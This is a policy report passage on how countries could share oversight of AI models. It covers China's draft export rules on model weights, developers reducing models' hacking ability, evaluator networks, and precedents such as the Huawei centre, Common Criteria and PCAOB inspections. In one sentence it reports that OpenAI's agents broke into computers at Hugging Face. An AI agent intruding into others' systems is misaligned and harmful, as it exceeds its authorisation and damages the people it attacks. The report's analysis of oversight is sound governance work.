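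The draft would require an export licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on certain measures. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models exceeded the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

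The top-ten condition could cover many more. It counts public rankings by Chinese and foreign testing organisations on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures. A foreign institute that ranked Model B's successor highly could therefore help bring it under the controls.

The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China calls "core data" and then offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. It would also ban exports of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

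The effect on foreign evaluators depends on how they get the model. The table covers models that would need a licence under the three conditions. It draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese news site IT Home (2026) reprinted.

| Route to the evaluator | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
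| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| New public release of weights | Licence, which the ministry says would be automatic |
| Weights or a checkpoint sent privately to an institute abroad | Licence |
| Model running on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Model running on another company's servers abroad | Licence |
| Online service, app or website | No licence |

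As written, then, the draft restricts private cooperation more than open publication. An evaluator could still download a newly published model, while a British institute that wanted an early checkpoint from Moonshot would have to wait for Moonshot to get a licence. Embedded evaluators would face the same difficulty if they took source code or architectural details out of China. The ministry promises automatic licences for some joint research, but doesn't mention safety testing in its answers.

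It is unclear how freely China would grant the automatic licences, because they still require an application, and a government that receives applications can start refusing them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, since weights already public would be exempt.

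China had apparently not adopted the draft by late November. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin still described the changes as proposed. But one part took effect on 16 October, and exporters must now register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) lists licensing model weights to a foreign user among the acts that require registration, and stresses that registration is not a licence. It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights publicly. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover such releases.

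### Models with reduced hacking ability

Some Chinese developers have begun to limit their models before any rule is final. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. In August, Z.ai instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

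These steps could protect people in every country, including those whose governments have no influence over the developers. Removing hacking material from the training data is harder to undo than adding a refusal, since a user who strips out the refusals still has a model that never learned the skill well. Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that this method is good but imperfect, and that no available method can remove a model's risk completely.

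An evaluator should test such claims before relying on them, because a small amount of further training might restore what the developer removed. If the weights are open, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on hacking examples and measure how much ability returns and how much training that takes. If the developer offers only an online service, the evaluator may have to report a low score without knowing how easily someone with the weights could raise it.

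New versions don't replace the old ones. Anyone who already has Kimi K3's weights can keep using its original hacking ability, so an overseer should keep its test results for each version and not assume that a safer successor makes the earlier model less dangerous. The ministry should keep the exact copy of Model B that it tested and choose a replacement now, while it still has time to test one.

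## Institutions for oversight shared between countries

The ministry has paid for its own tests of Model B, and ministries in other countries have probably paid for very similar ones. Sharing the work would save money. It might also get a reply from a developer that can ignore one small country more easily than ten.

Countries that want to share oversight have to settle who runs the tests, who sees the evidence, who decides how to respond, and who can compel a developer or another government to cooperate. So far they have made the most progress on the first two. They have nearly always left the decision about how to respond to each country, and they have rarely given anyone the power to compel cooperation.

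### The network of government institutes

The main international body for testing AI is a network of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 for what CAISI described as a "technical-level working meeting". Its mission statement sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing and guidance.

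In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. The network has since run joint exercises and written guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices for automated tests, along with questions the members had not settled. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

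The network has no legal powers. Its members "intend" and "plan" to act within their existing mandates. It cannot demand a model from a developer or make one member accept another's results, and it does not license evaluators. China is not a member, so if Model B's developer is Chinese, the network has no channel to the government with the most authority over that developer. The network can still help the ministry by improving the tests that anyone can run on downloaded weights.

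### Test once, share the results

In February 2025 the American institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to evaluate models on its behalf. Scale was the first outside evaluator given this role, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could have its model tested once and choose to share the results with institutes around the world. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities, and it hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the network.

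The plan was weak because developers could see their results before deciding whether to share them. If ten developers took the test and only the six with good scores shared them, the institutes would overestimate how well the whole group had done. The institutes could have prevented this by requiring each developer to commit to sharing before the test began. The first subjects were also mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are of little use for assessing the dangers that governments most want to know about.

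Progress has been slow. FedScoop reported on Scale's first benchmark under the partnership in October 2026, about 20 months after the agreement. There is no public sign that several countries have accepted the same Scale test in place of their own tests.

Scale's independence has also become harder to defend. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's competitors would have good reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model. Countries that rely on a shared evaluator therefore need a rule for changes in its ownership. The simplest rule is to let each country withdraw its recognition immediately.

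### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

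After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November".

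On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest but useful step, since the two countries' standards currently measure quite different things.

Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this. The next day, Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). There is no public report of a separate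 session of the dialogue that month. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel may be the most practical part of this. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which incidents to share and hire technical staff to handle them. Triolo's example of an incident worth reporting is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The ministry's government could receive a warning about Model B through this channel only if the US or China chose to pass it on.

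### The Huawei centre in Britain

Britain spent a decade testing equipment from the Chinese supplier Huawei with the company's cooperation. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine products that British telephone networks used or planned to use. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its work programme and sponsored security clearances for its staff, who needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020.

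From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from government and the telecoms industry. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that it also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. For 2020, Ernst & Young found that the controls worked, with four exceptions. In one, Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested.

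The board's confidence in the equipment fell as the centre learned more about it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* said the board could give "only limited assurance" of this. The cause appears to have been poor engineering. The journalists Li and Soo wrote at the time that the 2019 report found further serious defects but ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause.

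The centre could find defects, but it could not make Huawei better at engineering. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" in its software quality. One problem was an old operating system in many circuit boards. By the end of that year, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the affected circuit boards, another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and 25% still needed work.

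The evaluators also struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied code for eight product builds that the evaluators could match to the finished product. It promised to do the same for all its officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

Trade sanctions by a third country, the United States, then disrupted the arrangement. The United States tightened its rules again in May 2020, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. In July the British government told operators to stop buying certain Huawei equipment and to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions also slowed the centre's work, and in November Huawei moved it into a new company that was not under sanctions.

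An AI version of the Huawei evaluation centre could copy its vetted staff, the government's right to choose what to test and the yearly check on independence. It would also need to confirm that the tested model is the same as the one in use. This is much easier for an open-weight model than it was for Huawei's products, because the evaluator can compare file hashes in seconds. For a closed model, the evaluator would have to verify what the developer's servers were running.

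Speed would be a serious problem. The centre completed 24 product evaluations in 2020. The nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis studied released about 150 models a year between them, so a centre of this size would have to leave out most of them, even if minor versions were not counted. Its evaluators would also have less usable information, because a model's weights, unlike source code, are not written for engineers to read. Britain could order operators to remove Huawei's equipment, even if removal took seven years, but no order could retrieve every copy of Model B.

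Huawei put up with the centre because it wanted to keep selling to British networks. A developer that gives its model away has less reason to pay 39 people to look for faults in it.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. More than 30 countries have joined an arrangement to accept one another's certificates, so that a manufacturer does not have to repeat the evaluation in each of them. The process works like this:

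1. The manufacturer hires a laboratory that its national scheme has licensed.
2. The laboratory evaluates one version of the product, in one configuration, against a written list of security requirements.
3. The national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. The other members accept the certificate, up to an agreed level.

Experts from other member countries periodically check each body that issues certificates. Some members issue none and only accept other countries'.

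The standard has seven assurance levels, which grade how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, much as the AI Assurance Levels do for audits. Under the 2014 text of the arrangement, members accept certificates up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the laboratory used a set of requirements that experts from several countries wrote together for that type of product. Before 2014 the general limit was level 4, so the members chose to trust each other's certificates less unless they had first agreed on exactly what to test. They may also refuse a certificate when the product will protect classified information, and a certificate never obliges a government to buy anything.

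This is probably the best way for friendly countries to share AI tests. Institutes could start by accepting each other's results from simple, repeatable tests, such as whether known attacks can hijack a model with a given file hash. Once they had written a common method, they could also accept deeper tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons. The ministry would get a usable hijacking result for Model B without paying for it, and would only have to test its own mailbox and databases.

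The arrangement suits Model B better than Model A. A certificate covers a fixed version. Model B's weights file never changes, whereas the developer of a closed service like Model A may alter it every week. But attackers keep inventing new methods, so a certificate for Model B would become less informative over time. It should probably expire after months, whereas Common Criteria certificates last for years. If an institute withdrew the certificate, people would go on using their copies of the model.

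The larger obstacle is disagreement about what to measure. Manufacturers and governments can specify what a firewall must do, but nobody has an equally precise list of requirements for a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers questions about chemistry. China also shows that a common standard is not enough, because it has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but has not joined the arrangement.

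### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal and requires it to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. China refused to allow inspections on its territory, citing sovereignty and state secrets. For years the board could not force China to allow them, and Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York.

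In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A year later the board started that process by formally determining that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In July 2022 the American securities regulator added Alibaba to its list of companies at risk of a trading ban.

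The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities on 26 August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not copy them. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access.

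The threat of delisting succeeded within two years, after more than a decade of negotiation had failed. It worked because the companies had a lot to lose and China could satisfy the demand without changing its own accounting rules. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so some of the companies with the most sensitive records may have escaped inspection.

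Several of the terms could apply to AI. Inspectors could check the evaluators' work instead of the developers', choose their own sample, and read training records in a room without taking copies away. Meeting in a third country would also help. A country with a large market could offer access to that market in exchange for inspections.

The threat would affect only some developers. Alibaba still has an American listing and foreign cloud customers, but DeepSeek has no such listing to lose. The PCAOB's inspectors could also judge audits against the profession's detailed standards, whereas an inspector reading a developer's training records would often have to argue about whether they revealed a problem at all. State secrecy would be a greater obstacle than it was for the PCAOB, because China's draft export rules would restrict private cooperation with foreign institutes and the American hacking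 benchmark is classified.

### Three proposals for AI

Mutual recognition would require the fewest new institutions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that a single global regulator is unrealistic in the near term. They propose that national bodies, such as the AI institutes, accredit evaluators, and that countries share a platform with common rules for access, testing and data protection. Agreements between countries would cover whatever accreditation and the platform do not.

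Under mutual recognition, a developer could go to whichever country has the most lenient accreditor, and every other member would have to accept the result. Checks between members, like those in the Common Criteria, would reduce this risk, as would letting any member rerun a sample of the tests, which is easy with open weights. Mutual recognition would probably begin among countries that already trust one another. In that case, it would not give members access to a Chinese developer's closed records, but it would spread the cost of testing Chinese models.

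An international inspectorate is more ambitious. Its supporters often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed building toward something similar in stages. According to Roytburg, he would begin with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

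*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify countries according to how well they regulate their own developers, rather than inspect companies directly. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries specialised chips. Civil aviation works in a roughly similar way, since a country can restrict flights from another whose safety regulator is too weak. The proposal specifies who can enforce the rules, which most other plans leave open. But customs officers would find it very hard to tell which goods a company had made using a model from an uncertified country, especially a model that anybody can download and rename.

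The nuclear comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but a person can copy a model onto a disk without leaving any trace in the original. The large data centres needed for training are easier to find and count, so an inspectorate would do best to check training before a release. It could do little about Model B now. Nobody yet has the tools to carry out an audit at the highest levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

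A jointly staffed test centre would fall between these two. People from several countries would work in one building, test the same copies of each model, and publish one set of results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) suggests something similar, a joint safety project on the scale of the physics laboratory CERN, with access to advanced models. The centre could begin with open-weight models from every country, because it would need nobody's permission to test them. The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 was a small example.

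A testing centre shared between countries would make results harder to dismiss as propaganda, particularly if Chinese staff helped write the reports on Chinese models and American staff helped write those on American models. But every member would also be exposed to the centre's mistakes, so members should still run some of their own tests for the most harmful dangers.

### Chinese proposals

China has generally preferred to work through the United Nations and with developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions about an international institution for AI and called for a risk-based system of testing and assessment. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organization mainly as a way to share AI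 more widely. There is no public sign yet that it will test models or inspect developers.

Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree than their governments have. In September 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Venice and proposed that national safety authorities agree on registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", signs of danger that would trigger a planned response. Registration would be especially useful to the ministry, because Model B's developer would have a contact in its home country who had to answer another government's questions.

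The table compares these arrangements. The last three rows describe proposals, so their details could change.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network (NAAIMES) | Each institute, sometimes jointly | Members, as far as each chooses to share | Each country | Nobody |
| Scale AI agreement | Scale, with tests written jointly with the US institute | The developer, then any institute it chooses | Each country and developer | Nobody |
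| US–China dialogue | Nobody yet | Each government, after an incident, if the other reports it | Each government | Nobody |
| Huawei centre | Vetted staff of a centre that Huawei owned | The centre, the NCSC and British operators | The British government and the operators | Britain, by restricting purchases |
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratories | The laboratory and its national certification body; others get the certificate and a report | Each country | Buyers that insist on a certificate |
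| Audit inspections in China | American inspectors check the audit firms' work | The inspectors, with some papers for viewing only | The PCAOB on access and audit quality | The United States, by banning trading in shares |
| Mutual recognition for AI | Evaluators that each country accredits | The evaluator and its accreditor; others get a report | Each country | Buyers and national regulators |
| International inspectorate | International inspectors, or national regulators that they check | The inspectors, under secrecy rules | The organisation on compliance; members on penalties | Members, through trade or access to chips |
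| Joint test centre | Staff from several countries | All participating countries | Each country | Nobody, unless members make testing a condition of sale |

### Sovereignty and security

Many governments will not let a foreign body decide which models their companies may release. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and China defended its control over audit papers for years. Countries can still share evidence while making their own decisions, as Common Criteria members have done for decades. This approach suits mutual recognition and a joint centre, but it suits an inspectorate less well, because an inspectorate is of little use unless its findings have consequences.

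The security objection is harder to meet because a foreign inspector could steal a model or learn how to build one. Tlaie and Farrell think testing on the developer's premises is the best format but not yet feasible, and they warn that remote testing exposes the model to theft by other states. A shared hacking test would also show each side what the other knows how to look for.

Vetted staff, viewing rooms and secure enclaves would reduce these risks. Even with them, Washington would not agree to run its classified benchmark in front of Chinese officials, and it would probably be wrong to try to persuade it. Rival countries could start with open-weight models, whose weights are already public, and with dangers that threaten both sides, such as biological weapons. They could also tell each other that a flaw exists and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it.

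Poorer countries worry instead about being denied technology. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Heavy testing requirements could favour the large American companies that sell closed models, because they can afford the tests. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that when his company was under attack in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model.

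A shared institution can answer part of this objection by testing closed and open models against the same published criteria and charging small developers little or nothing. It should also give developing countries a say in which languages and uses it tests. Kenya is the only African country in the current network. A country that helped write the tests would be better able to tell a safety rule from a trade barrier, and could still choose the open Chinese model if the results supported it.
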